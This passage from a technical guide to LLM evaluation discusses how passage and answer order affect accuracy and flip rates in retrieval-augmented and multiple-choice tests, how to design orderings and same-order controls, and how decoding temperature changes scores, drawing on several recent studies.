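Li and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or how many marks changed between positions. If about 8% of marks differed between any two positions, a model with no position effect would have an average gap of 2.1 points, the same as GPT-5.2's in English. That gap would be surprising only if fewer than about 3% of marks differed. DeepSeek-V4's gap of 2.7 points would be surprising only if fewer than about 5% differed. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 6.8 points would be hard to explain by chance unless more than 30% differed, so that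 model probably has a real position effect.

Some evidence suggests that the smaller gaps aren't entirely noise either. Li and colleagues found that most models did better with the gold passage near the beginning or the end, and chance alone is unlikely to produce that pattern in so many models. However, the models all answered the same questions, so their results aren't eight independent confirmations.

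The table also contains gaps of 2.1, 2.3 and 2.7 points, which are impossible if each model answered 500 questions and each answer was either right or wrong. Every accuracy would then be a multiple of 0.2 points, and so would the gap between any two. The calculation must have involved something else, such as partial marks, averages over several runs or a different number of answers. This probably doesn't change the overall pattern, but it is another reason not to give much weight to a difference of half a point.

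An evaluator can avoid the upward bias by choosing a comparison in advance, such as accuracy with the gold passage first minus accuracy with it in the middle. That difference can be negative, and it averages zero if position has no effect. Behera and colleagues used such comparisons and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with its results at all ten positions. An evaluator who wants to keep the best-minus-worst gap can shuffle the position labels within each question thousands of times, recalculating the gap each time, to see how large a gap chance would produce from the same marks.

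*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) tested models that process many inputs together, using the variation between random selections of inputs as its baseline. The gaps between the best and worst input orders were larger than this variation, so a lucky selection is an unlikely explanation for them. A separate problem with some of the accuracies is that two models gave invalid responses around 90% of the time or more, often after reaching the 20,000-token output limit.

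Many answers can be unstable even when the position effect is small, as in the example of model A, which had 80 unstable items. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports average flip rates of 24–50% across six orderings in 18 models that take images as well as text.

### Distracting passages and real search results

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers questions from search results. The search system may return several passages with the answer, or none. It also tends to return distracting passages, which are about the right subject but don't contain the answer. The passage in the library item about a school that opened in 1931 is an example.

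Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting a passage is by giving a model only that passage and the question, with instructions to decline if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage)

They called a passage a hard distractor if this was above 0.8 and a weak one if it was below 0.2. Then they moved the gold passage through five places, using 1,500 questions from three benchmarks. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model:

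| Other four passages | Gold 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weak distractors | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Three weak, with a hard one in 5th place | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With weak distractors, accuracy differed by 3.7 points between the best and worst positions, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that position changed accuracy by at most about five points in their controlled tests. Adding one hard distractor in the last position lowered accuracy by 6.7 to 7.9 points wherever the gold passage was. Hard distractors were more harmful in the positions where the gold passage helped most. In prompts without a gold passage, the model gave an answer 36–44% of the time when the hard distractor was at the beginning or end, and 28–34% when it was in between.

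This symmetry matters in real searches because hard distractors look relevant, so a search system tends to rank them near the top along with the gold passage. With the better search systems in the study, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. An order that gives high-ranked passages the best places therefore helps both the gold passage and the hard distractors.

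Cuconasu and colleagues tested this with the top five search results for each question. They compared random order with four others, including search order, reversed search order and an order that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions that had worked best in the controlled test. None was significantly better than random order for any of the four models. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.0% with random order and 71.7% with the order based on the controlled test. Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.6% with random order and 74.3% with the order based on the controlled test.

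Passage order may still make a difference in practice. A comparison with random order is weak evidence about the difference between two particular orders, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that two orders are equally good. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 68.5% with passages in search order and 71.3% in reverse order, which puts the top result closest to the question. Reverse order scored at least slightly higher than search order for all four models, and also for Qwen with each of the other three search systems. Some of those differences were under 0.1 points, and the comparisons overlap, but a product that always uses search order might lose a little accuracy.

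*Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) re-examined this kind of experiment with newer models. It repeatedly drew question sets of different sizes and found that small sets could hide or exaggerate an order effect. When the passages came from a search system, the effects of their order and number depended strongly on search quality and the model. Some of its results differed from those of a recent industry study, which it attributed to choices such as using too few questions and having language models mark the answers. Cuconasu and colleagues also used a language model to mark answers.

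### When the first passage wins by 16 points or more

Some recent studies found much larger effects. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested open models on questions about pictures, giving them one gold passage and nine wrong ones that a search system had ranked highly. They ran three models with seven or eight billion parameters on two benchmarks of about 500 questions. In all six cases, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.2% with the gold passage first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last, so accuracy did not rise again at the end as it would in a U-shaped pattern.

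The pictures don't seem to cause the gap. In three of the six cases, the researchers removed the picture and changed nothing else, and the gap didn't shrink in any of them. The same three models also answered 500 text-only questions from the 2023 dataset, where accuracy was only 5.2 to 7.4 points higher for the first position than for the last. Since the models were the same, much of the difference in gap size must come from the questions and passages. The study doesn't separate the effects of those two, but the benchmarks with pictures had especially confusing wrong passages.

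When the gold passage was last and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly, it often took its answer from whichever passage was first. To check whether this was only because the first passage was usually the most relevant of the wrong ones, the researchers reversed the order of the nine wrong passages, putting the least relevant first and the most relevant ninth. The model's wrong answers then matched the first passage 73 times and the ninth passage 7 times, so position mattered much more than relevance for this model.

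The problem was smaller in a larger model, but Qwen2.5-VL-32B was still 10.5 points more accurate with the gold passage first than last (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 13.9 points). Even with the same 496 questions used at both positions, the interval extends about three points either way, which again suggests that a two-point gap on 500 questions can establish little. The study didn't test any of the strongest models of 2026.

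*Lost at the End* also helps to explain why rearranging real search results improves accuracy so little. For 254 questions, the search system had ranked the gold passage in its top ten. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47.6% with the passage where the system had put it, 50.8% with it moved to first place and 42.1% with it moved to last. Moving it from first to last lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, but the system's own order scored only 3.1 points below the best one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A good search system already puts many gold passages near the top, so a model that favours early text has less to gain from reordering.

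### Why the studies disagree

The results are easier to reconcile with the wrong passages listed next to the gaps.

| Test | Model | Wrong passages in each prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lost in the Middle* | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 19 from a search | 22.0, first minus tenth |
| Li and colleagues, English | GPT-5.2 | 19 at random | 2.1, best minus worst |
| Cuconasu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 weak distractors | 3.7, best minus worst |
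| Liu and colleagues, pictures | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters | 9 ranked highly by a search | 16–26, first minus last |

Gaps are large when the model is old or small and the wrong passages came from a search system. They are smaller when the wrong passages were random or chosen because they rarely mislead. This pattern is consistent with position acting as a tiebreaker. The model will usually find the answer anywhere if only one passage could plausibly contain it, but if several could, a preference for the first or last position may decide which one the model uses.

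Experiments that vary the type of wrong passage partly support this. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) repeated an earlier study with two old models, Llama 2 and MPT. Distracting passages lowered accuracy wherever the gold passage was. Random passages did not lower accuracy when the gold passage was next to the question, but they lowered Llama 2's accuracy when the gold passage was farther away.

If the search system misses the gold passage, the passage's position can't matter, and the miss can lower accuracy far more than any position effect in a current model. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared models' accuracy on long documents when they were given only the gold pages and when they were given the top three pages from a search. With the search results, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower when the search had found every gold page, and 35 to 39 points lower when it had missed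 one. If order hardly affects a product's overall accuracy, the reason may therefore simply be that its search often fails.

In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9, even when the search had found every gold page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. Interference from the other pages probably caused the errors, but the test didn't vary page order, so it doesn't show whether order contributed.

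The gold passage is always present in the 400-question test, so the effect of its position will probably depend most on the models and on how convincing the other four passages are. If A and B are leading models and the other passages cover unrelated subjects, moving the gold passage might change average accuracy by no more than a point or two. With small open models and passages like the one about the school, the change could easily be larger than the two-point gap between A and B.

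## Choosing the orders to run and counting changed answers

The 400-question test should measure average accuracy over all 120 orderings of each item's five passages, but that would take 48,000 runs per model. With ten passages, a single item would have more than 3.6 million orderings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, consider the computation needed to average over every order unacceptable for long lists. Evaluators therefore run a small selection of orders, and their choice determines which order effects a test can detect.

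### Which orders to run

| Design | Runs per item | Runs for 400 items | Place of the gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen order | 1 | 400 | Wherever the file has it |
| One seeded shuffle per item | 1 | 400 | Each place for about 80 items |
| Rotation | 5 | 2,000 | Each place once for every item |
| Sweep of gold positions | 5 | 2,000 | Each place once for every item |
| All permutations | 120 | 48,000 | Each place 24 times for every item |

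A frozen order suits a test that copies a product with a fixed order, but it can mislead in other tests. If the script that built the items always put the gold passage first, the score measures accuracy only for that position. If the gold passage's position varies from item to item, comparing accuracy between positions also means comparing different sets of questions.

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found a clear case of this problem in multiple-choice questions. In one of their methods, the model scored each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, so the option's place in the list couldn't matter. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini got 77.4% of questions right when the correct answer was fourth in the original list, and 83.5–86.6% when it was first, second or third. Many of the fourth options were like "all of the above", which is hard to judge alone. When questions with such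 an option as the correct answer were excluded, accuracy for fourth place rose to 82.6%.

A seeded shuffle gives each item its own random order. The seed is a number that starts the random generator, so running the program again with the same seed produces the same orders. The shuffle takes no more computation than a fixed order, and its expected score is the average over all 120 orderings. Because each item runs only once, the results can't be used to tell whether any particular answer depends on order.

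Rotation repeatedly moves the first passage to the end until every passage has been first. With passages A to E, the five orders are ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Each passage occupies each place once, but its neighbours hardly change. B comes immediately after A in four of the five rotations (80%) but in only 24 of the 120 possible permutations (20%), and no rotation puts C immediately after A.

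Shuffling each item's passages once before rotating them keeps the original file order from determining which passages are neighbours, but rotation still keeps the same neighbours together within an item. An evaluator who can run ten orders per item can balance both position and neighbours. The ten orders are ABECD, its reverse DCEBA, and four more made from each by repeatedly replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet (E becomes A). Across the ten orders, each passage occupies each place twice and comes immediately after each other passage twice.

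A sweep, the design Li and colleagues used, moves only the gold passage. It is better for measuring a position effect than for estimating an average over orders, because the same wrong passage comes first in four of the five orders, and some small models take many of their wrong answers from the first passage. Evaluators can combine designs. *Stable-RAG* (2026) moved the gold document to different positions on 1,000 sampled questions, and separately compared the search engine's order with a shuffled one.

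Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the model instead. Their method lets passages attend to each other in both directions, then assigns each passage a position based on the strength of that attention rather than its order in the prompt. They prove that the output no longer depends on passage order. However, the evaluator needs access to the model's internal calculations, which developers' online services don't provide. The score also applies to a modified model that most users don't run.

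For the 400 questions, shuffling each item's passages once and then running all five rotations is a reasonable compromise. It requires 2,000 runs per model, balances the average across passage positions, and shows which answers change with the order.

### Saving the orders and checking the items

The evaluator should generate the orders before running any model and save them as lists. Anyone can then rebuild the exact prompt from an entry such as "item 17, run 2: 3, 1, 5, 2, 4". Saving only the seed may not be enough, because another version of the software can produce different orders from the same seed. For its Facet-Probe test, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* saved the orders in advance and used them for all 18 models. It also saved the search results so that every model received the same text.

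Reordering passages changes the meaning of some items. A question that begins "According to the second passage" has a different answer after a shuffle, and a passage that says "as noted above" may no longer have anything above it. Facet-Probe checked two sets of multi-image questions for wording that referred to an image's position, and excluded 52 of the 70 items in one set but only 5 of the 200 in the other. Hanna and Feng found options such as "all of the above" or "neither of the above" in 78 of their 1,140 questions from MMLU. An evaluator can find most of these items by searching for words such as "first", "above", "latter" and "following", and then read them.

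The prompt may also give the order a meaning. If the instructions say that the best match comes first, shuffling the search results makes that statement false, and a model that changes its answer may be following the instructions correctly. The evaluator can keep the statement and test the product's real order, or delete it and test shuffled orders. The evaluator also has to decide whether passage numbers stay in place or move with the passages. In the 400-question test, the numbers are part of the template, so whichever passage comes first is labeled "Passage 1".

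### What a flip rate counts

The flip rate is the share of items whose answer changes at least once across the K orderings that the evaluator ran:

flip rate = (1/N) Σ_i 1[a_i1, a_i2, …, a_iK are not all the same]

Here a_ik is the model's answer to item i under ordering k, and the bracket equals 1 when at least two answers differ. The comparison should ignore differences in wording, so that "1924" and "in 1924" count as the same answer. For multiple-choice questions, it has to match the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, because the correct letter changes when the options move.

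Accuracy can stay still while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 items under two orders:

| | Right under order 2 | Wrong under order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right under order 1 | 84 | 6 |
| Wrong under order 1 | 6 | 4 |

The model gets 90 of the 100 items right under each order. Six items go from right to wrong and another six go from wrong to right, so they cancel out in the accuracy score, but all twelve count as changed answers. The flip rate is therefore at least 12%. It could be as high as 16%, because the model might give two different wrong answers to each of the four items it never gets right.

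Hanna and Feng found this pattern when they rotated the answer options of their MMLU questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer to 22.5% of the questions across the rotations, but its accuracy hardly depended on the correct option's position, with a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points across the four positions. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to reason before answering removed most of its overall preference for certain positions, reducing this standard deviation from 5.56 points to 0.81, but its flip rate barely changed, from 54.7% to 53.3%.

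Like worst-case accuracy, a flip rate depends on the number of orderings. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to an item in 90% of orderings and one other answer in the remaining 10%. Two randomly chosen orderings will disagree about 18% of the time, but six will include at least one disagreement about 47% of the time, even though the model is equally stable in both cases.

### Flip rates in Facet-Probe

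Two of Facet-Probe's experiments involved only text. One reordered three to six short passages in a flat list, and the other reordered two to six ranked documents. These are the flip rates across six random orderings for some of the models, which the researchers ran in May 2026:

| Model | Passages | Ranked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
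| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 33% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 34% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 72% | 41% |
| Average of all 18 models | 41% | 26% |

More capable models generally had lower flip rates, but none of the 18 gave the same answers in every order. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to how often its answers would change. In a separate test on medical questions, seven models stated their confidence, and their flip rates exceeded the doubt they expressed by 9 to 62 points.

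These rates probably overstate what the 400-question test would show. The researchers didn't require the passages to contain the answer, so a model sometimes had to guess. They also compared short answers as text after standardising them, which could count some differences in wording as flips. The comparison between companies is also uneven. Gemini ran at temperature zero, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's services rejected a temperature setting for these models, so Claude and ChatGPT ran with their developers' sampling settings.

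When the researchers kept only the items on which all six orderings agreed, the six commercial models ranked exactly as before, so unstable items did not decide which model came first. In Parupudi's experiment, by contrast, neighbouring models were almost tied on the questions whose marks never changed.

### Subtracting the changes that happen anyway

Because answers can change between identical runs even at temperature zero, some of the flips in a reordering test would have happened without any reordering. A same-order control estimates how many by running one ordering of each item as many times as the main test runs different ones. Facet-Probe's researchers subtract one rate from the other:

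excess from ordering = flip rate across orderings − flip rate with the same order

The reported comparison covers the two Gemini models at temperature zero. MedXpertQA contains difficult medical questions, given here with retrieved passages, and MedFrameQA contains medical questions about several images.

| Test | Model | Same order, six runs | Six orderings | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
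| MedXpertQA, passages | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |
| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| MedFrameQA, images | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |

On MedXpertQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate without any reordering was more than half its flip rate with reordering. When the researchers reordered the options of general multiple-choice questions, the excess over the rate without reordering was larger, at about 51–75% of the flip rate. The differences in the table have wide margins of error because, with 150 items, the study's 95% interval for a flip rate extends about eight points either way. But all four differences are in the same direction, so it is unlikely that order had no effect on these models.

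The subtraction doesn't show which flips order caused, because an item can change for both reasons. The control also has to use the same model, items and number of runs. Facet-Probe has no equivalent control for Claude or ChatGPT, so its flip rates for them can't be split this way. A smaller check suggests that the split could matter a lot. When the researchers sent each prompt three times unchanged, the answers differed in 29% of cases for ChatGPT 5.5 and 6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

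The researchers then took the majority answer from each set of three calls, and the flip rates across orderings changed by no more than four points. They take this as evidence that random variation doesn't cause most of the flips, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. A majority vote makes answers more consistent when the model clearly prefers one, but if the model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the majority of three calls is as unpredictable as a single call.

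The 400-question test already includes one run of each question in each of the five rotated orders. A matching control would pick one of those orders at random for each question and run it four more times, adding 1,600 runs per model. The random choice matters because a model may answer less consistently in some orders than in others.

### Higher temperatures hide the effect of order

Raising the temperature makes more answers change in the control, where the prompt stays the same, so changing the order can add fewer flips. Suppose that at temperature zero a model answers "1924" in four of six orderings and "1931" in the other two, and never varies in the control. The item always flips across orderings and never in the control, so the difference is 100 points.

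Now suppose that at a higher temperature the model says "1924" 80% of the time in the same four orderings and 30% of the time in the other two. If we run each of the six orderings once, we will see both answers about 96% of the time. If we run one of the four better orderings six times, we will see both about 74% of the time. The difference is now only 22 points, even though changing the order can still move the probability of a correct answer by 50 points.

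Facet-Probe's results follow this pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average excess for reordered passages fell from 5.1 points at temperature zero to 1.3 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. For ranked documents, it fell from 2.4 to 0.8. Facet-Probe also measured how much accuracy varied between orders after removing the variation it attributed to sampling. This measure fell proportionally much less, from 13.4 points to 10.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 17.3 to 14.1 for Gemini 3 Flash when answer options were reordered.

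A small excess at a high temperature is therefore poor evidence that order doesn't matter. An evaluator who needs to test at such a temperature can run each ordering several times and compare the share of correct answers for each item across orderings. With 400 questions, running each of five orderings five times means generating 10,000 answers. If that is too many, testing at temperature zero makes the effect of order easier to see, but it may not match the way people use the model.

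### Shuffled answer choices on the LSAT

Flip rates can also be very low. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from ten past versions of the American law school admission test. Each model answered every question with the five answer choices in their original order and again after one seeded shuffle. In a separate experiment, each model answered the unshuffled questions five times.

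| Model | Marks changed by the shuffle | Questions with different answers in five identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 6.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 25.0% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 29.7% | 64.7% |

The shuffle changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points for the six larger models. Between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another.

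The two columns aren't directly comparable, because five runs have more chances to disagree than two. Even if only one answer out of five is different, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree, so comparing two identical runs would show, on average, at least 40% of the figure in the last column. That is at least 2.9% for GPT-5, well above the 0.5% that changed with the shuffle, and at least 4.4% for QwQ-32B, not far below 6.2%. Shuffling the choices seems to have changed little beyond what repetition alone would change. But the conditions may have differed slightly, since GPT-5 scored 98.8% in the original test and 97.3% in the first of the five runs.

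Ku reaches a similar conclusion about the two small models because roughly equal numbers of their marks changed in each direction. The repeated runs are better evidence, since that balance shows only that neither order was better on average. The changes in the 100-item example are balanced in the same way, and order could have caused all 12 of them.

Much of the contrast with Facet-Probe comes from how each study counts changes and how hard its questions are. Ku compared two orders and counted changed marks, while Facet-Probe compared six and counted changed answers. The LSAT was also easy for the larger models. GPT-5 was right 98.8% of the time in one order and 98.7% in the other, so at most 2.5% of its marks could have changed. An easy benchmark can make a model look more stable than it would be on harder questions.

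### Swapped pairs and uncertain questions

Tests with only two options show how much the effect of order depends on difficulty. In *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025) gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. The models answered every question with the options in both orders, first with a passage that contained the answer and then without the passage. In another test, the models chose which of two replies from an online debate forum had changed someone's mind. Each table cell gives accuracy with the correct option first, then with it second.

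| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Debate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 91.8%, 90.7% | 69.5%, 66.2% | 30.2%, 82.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 93.0%, 90.9% | 76.5%, 61.2% | 32.1%, 80.8% |
| Gemini 2 | 93.0%, 91.3% | 69.3%, 76.2% | 47.0%, 76.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92.3%, 91.2% | 63.7%, 76.1% | 17.8%, 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0%, 84.6% | 66.2%, 28.8% | 41.1%, 75.8% |

With the passage, order changed accuracy by about one or two points for every model except Llama. Without the passage, order changed accuracy by 3 to 15 points for those four models and by 37 points for Llama, but Llama also gave over 2,000 invalid responses when the correct answer was second. On the debate replies, all five models strongly favoured the second option. Order changed Phi-4's accuracy by 64 points, so at least 64% of its answers must have switched between correct and incorrect.

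Labruna and colleagues write that the bias grows "exponentially" with uncertainty, but they tested too few levels of difficulty to establish that. The bias clearly does increase, which fits the idea that models use position as a tiebreaker. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this bias from online discussions, where a later reply often rebuts a weaker earlier one.

Reversing the order can also change a language model's answer when it judges which of two pieces of writing is better. @LechMazur (2026), announcing a benchmark on X, reported that the median model changed its choice in 45% of decisive cases when the order of two texts was reversed. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, 66%. The texts were lightly edited versions of the same story, so they often differed little in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used 1,120 pairs of ordinary answers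 and found inconsistent judgments in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The rate was much lower in *TrialJev*, where Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) trained models to decide whether a patient was eligible for a clinical trial. Swapping the letters of the two options changed only 2–5% of those models' predictions.

Judging experiments also show that strong effects on individual items can cancel out. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first response on 17 of 29 questions and the second response, or neither, on the other 12, which is close to balanced. Yet position had a statistically significant effect on its choices for 24 of the 29 questions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that replacing a fixed order with a balanced set of orders changed the top-ranked response on 15–41% of prompts. The judge with the least average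 bias still changed its top choice on 21–38% of prompts.

These results explain how changing the passage order can flip many answers but have only a small effect on average accuracy. Moving a passage helps the model on some questions and hurts it on others, depending on which wrong passages are nearby and how convincing they are. These gains and losses offset each other in the average, but the flip rate counts both. It also includes changes from one wrong answer to another and changes that would have happened without reordering, and it keeps growing as the evaluator tries more orders. A 10% flip rate and a one-point position effect on the 400-question test can therefore both be correct.

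A flip is still useful information about an item. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference answer on 60–69% of the pairs where swapping the order didn't change their choice, and on 47–51% of the pairs where it did. The second figure has to be near 50%, because a judge that reverses its choice between two options is right in exactly one of the two orders. The first figure is more informative because it shows that even a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders is wrong about a third of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2024) measures separately how stable a judge is when the prompt is repeated and when the order is swapped.

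### Voting over orders and changing the prompt

One way to deal with unstable answers is to run several orders and take the most common answer. This raises accuracy on unstable items that the model usually gets right, but can lower it on the others. In the invented results for models A and B, A got 80 items right in four orderings out of five. A vote would count all of them as correct and raise A's score from 86% to 90%. B got ten items right in only two orderings. If its three wrong answers to each of those items agreed, a vote would lower its score from 83.5% to 82.5%.

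The gains in real tests are small. Across 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* gives these averages for Gemini:

| Method | Calls per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 62.9% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 64.8% |
| Majority of six | 6 | 64.0% |
| Two calls, answering only if they agree | 2 | 64.8% of the items answered |

The last method left about 20% of items unanswered, so it is better suited to finding unstable items than to raising accuracy. On text questions, two calls found between 47% and 80% of the items whose answers changed across six orderings.

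Hanna and Feng had similar results with a majority vote over rotations of the answer options. On MMLU, voting raised accuracy by 0.3 points for GPT-4.1 mini, 1.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, but it took four times as many calls. Voting also measures a different system than averaging scores over orders does, and users will get the voting accuracy only if the product also uses voting.

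Changing the prompt is even less reliable. Facet-Probe tested a prompt that told Gemini to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering. On MedXpertQA, this reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 30% to 18%, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's from 26% to 30%. Adding a second step, in which the model reconciled several attempts, brought Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate back up to 29%. Rewriting the evidence made no difference for either model on mathematics questions with images. The tests used only 50 or 100 items each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on MedXpertQA was 20% in the same-order experiment, so the starting figure of 30% may have been unusually high. A short note in the prompt about order raised flip rates by an average of two points across five models.

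Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning limit from about 1,000 tokens to 24,000 lowered its flip rate on the difficult questions in MedXpertQA from 41% to 28%. On easier multiple-choice questions, the rate stayed at about 11% whatever the limit.

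## Choosing a decoding temperature

After choosing the passage orders, the evaluator has to decide how the models will pick tokens, mainly whether to use greedy decoding or to sample at a temperature above zero. Greedy accuracy and average sampled accuracy are different quantities that can differ by many points for the same model, so switching from sampling to greedy decoding does more than remove noise from the measurement.

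### Two scores from one set of probabilities

Suppose a test has three questions with two possible answers each, and the model answers with a single token. At a temperature of 1, its probabilities of answering correctly are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Greedy decoding always gets the first two questions right and the third wrong, so it scores 67%. Sampling at temperature 1 scores (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 60% on average.

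With only two answers, the temperature formula simplifies to

p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

where p is the probability of a correct answer at temperature 1 and p_T is the probability at temperature T.

| Temperature | First question | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 55.1% | 39.6% | 56.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 15.5% | 61.2% |
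| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 88.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most probable answer more often, whether or not that answer is correct. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy by about nine points on each of the first two questions but reduces it by more than 14 on the third, so the average rises by only about one point. Greedy decoding can also score lower than sampling. If the probabilities of a correct answer on the three questions were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, greedy decoding would score 33% and sampling at temperature 1 would average 57%.

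The two scores can rank models differently. Suppose each of the 400 questions has two possible answers. At temperature 1, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, while model B has a 95% chance on 320 of them and a 5% chance on the other 80. Greedy decoding gives A 100% and B 80%, while sampling gives A 60% and B 77%. Greedy accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct answer is the most probable one, however small the margin. Sampled accuracy is the chance that a user at that temperature gets a correct answer, so B is better for that user.

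Averaging more sampled runs on the three questions brings the score closer to 60%, not to the greedy score of 67%. A majority vote approaches the greedy score, because with enough votes the more probable answer nearly always wins, but this can take many runs. With five runs, the majority answer to the second question is right only 68% of the time.

### One path through a long chain of reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, many different chains of thought can end in the same answer. The answer's probability is the sum of theirs:

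P(answer a) = Σ P(chain c), over all chains c that end in a

Greedy decoding follows only one chain, which may lead to an answer that the model would rarely give if it were sampled many times.

Suppose the model can start its reasoning on the library question in three ways. It starts with the passage about the school 40% of the time, and then always answers "1931". It starts with the passage about the library 35% of the time and with a restatement of the question 25% of the time, and in both cases it always answers "1924", which is correct. The correct answer has a total probability of 60%, but greedy decoding takes the most probable start and answers "1931".

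| Temperature | Chance of answering "1924" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 37.8% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0% |

With a one-token answer, a lower temperature can only make the most probable answer more frequent. In this example it makes that answer less frequent, because the probability of "1924" is split between two starts, each less probable than the start that leads to "1931". A majority vote over many chains sampled at temperature 1 would therefore pick "1924", while greedy decoding would pick "1931"; with a one-token answer, the two methods would agree. If the most probable start had led to the correct answer, greedy decoding would have done better than sampling.

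Sampling is also more likely to ruin the answer in a longer response. If each token in a 1,000-token response has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer, only 37% of responses will avoid such a mistake. If a lower temperature cut that chance to 0.01%, 90% would avoid one. This calculation ignores reasoning models' ability to notice and correct some of their mistakes. Because the two effects can oppose each other, the best temperature for a particular test is hard to predict.

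### What temperature sweeps have found

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) ran a temperature sweep, testing Phi-4, a small open model, at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds at each. In the task, a model turned an arithmetic expression such as (A + B) × C into a short word problem. A model then had to recover the expression from the word problem alone, and software checked whether the result was mathematically equivalent to the original.

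Accuracy was 35.7% at temperature zero, 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. The standard deviation between seeds stayed below 1.5 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Some of the drop came from word problems that broke the rules, for example by including mathematical symbols. The share of word problems that passed a filter fell from 89.6% to 70.5%. If the sweep counted rejected word problems as failures, as the main experiment did, accuracy on the ones that passed still fell by half, from about 40% to 20%.

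Accuracy fell most on complicated expressions, dropping from 34.6% to 12.7% on those with five levels of nested operations. On those with two levels, it stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature, though that range is rough because the full test set has only 15 such expressions. The pattern is what one would expect if each extra step adds another chance of a sampling error.

Suau and colleagues call accuracy "relatively stable" up to a temperature of 0.4 and think moderate temperatures are unlikely to change how models rank. But five points is more than twice the gap the evaluator is trying to measure between A and B, and testing one model at several temperatures can't show whether the ranking of models changes.

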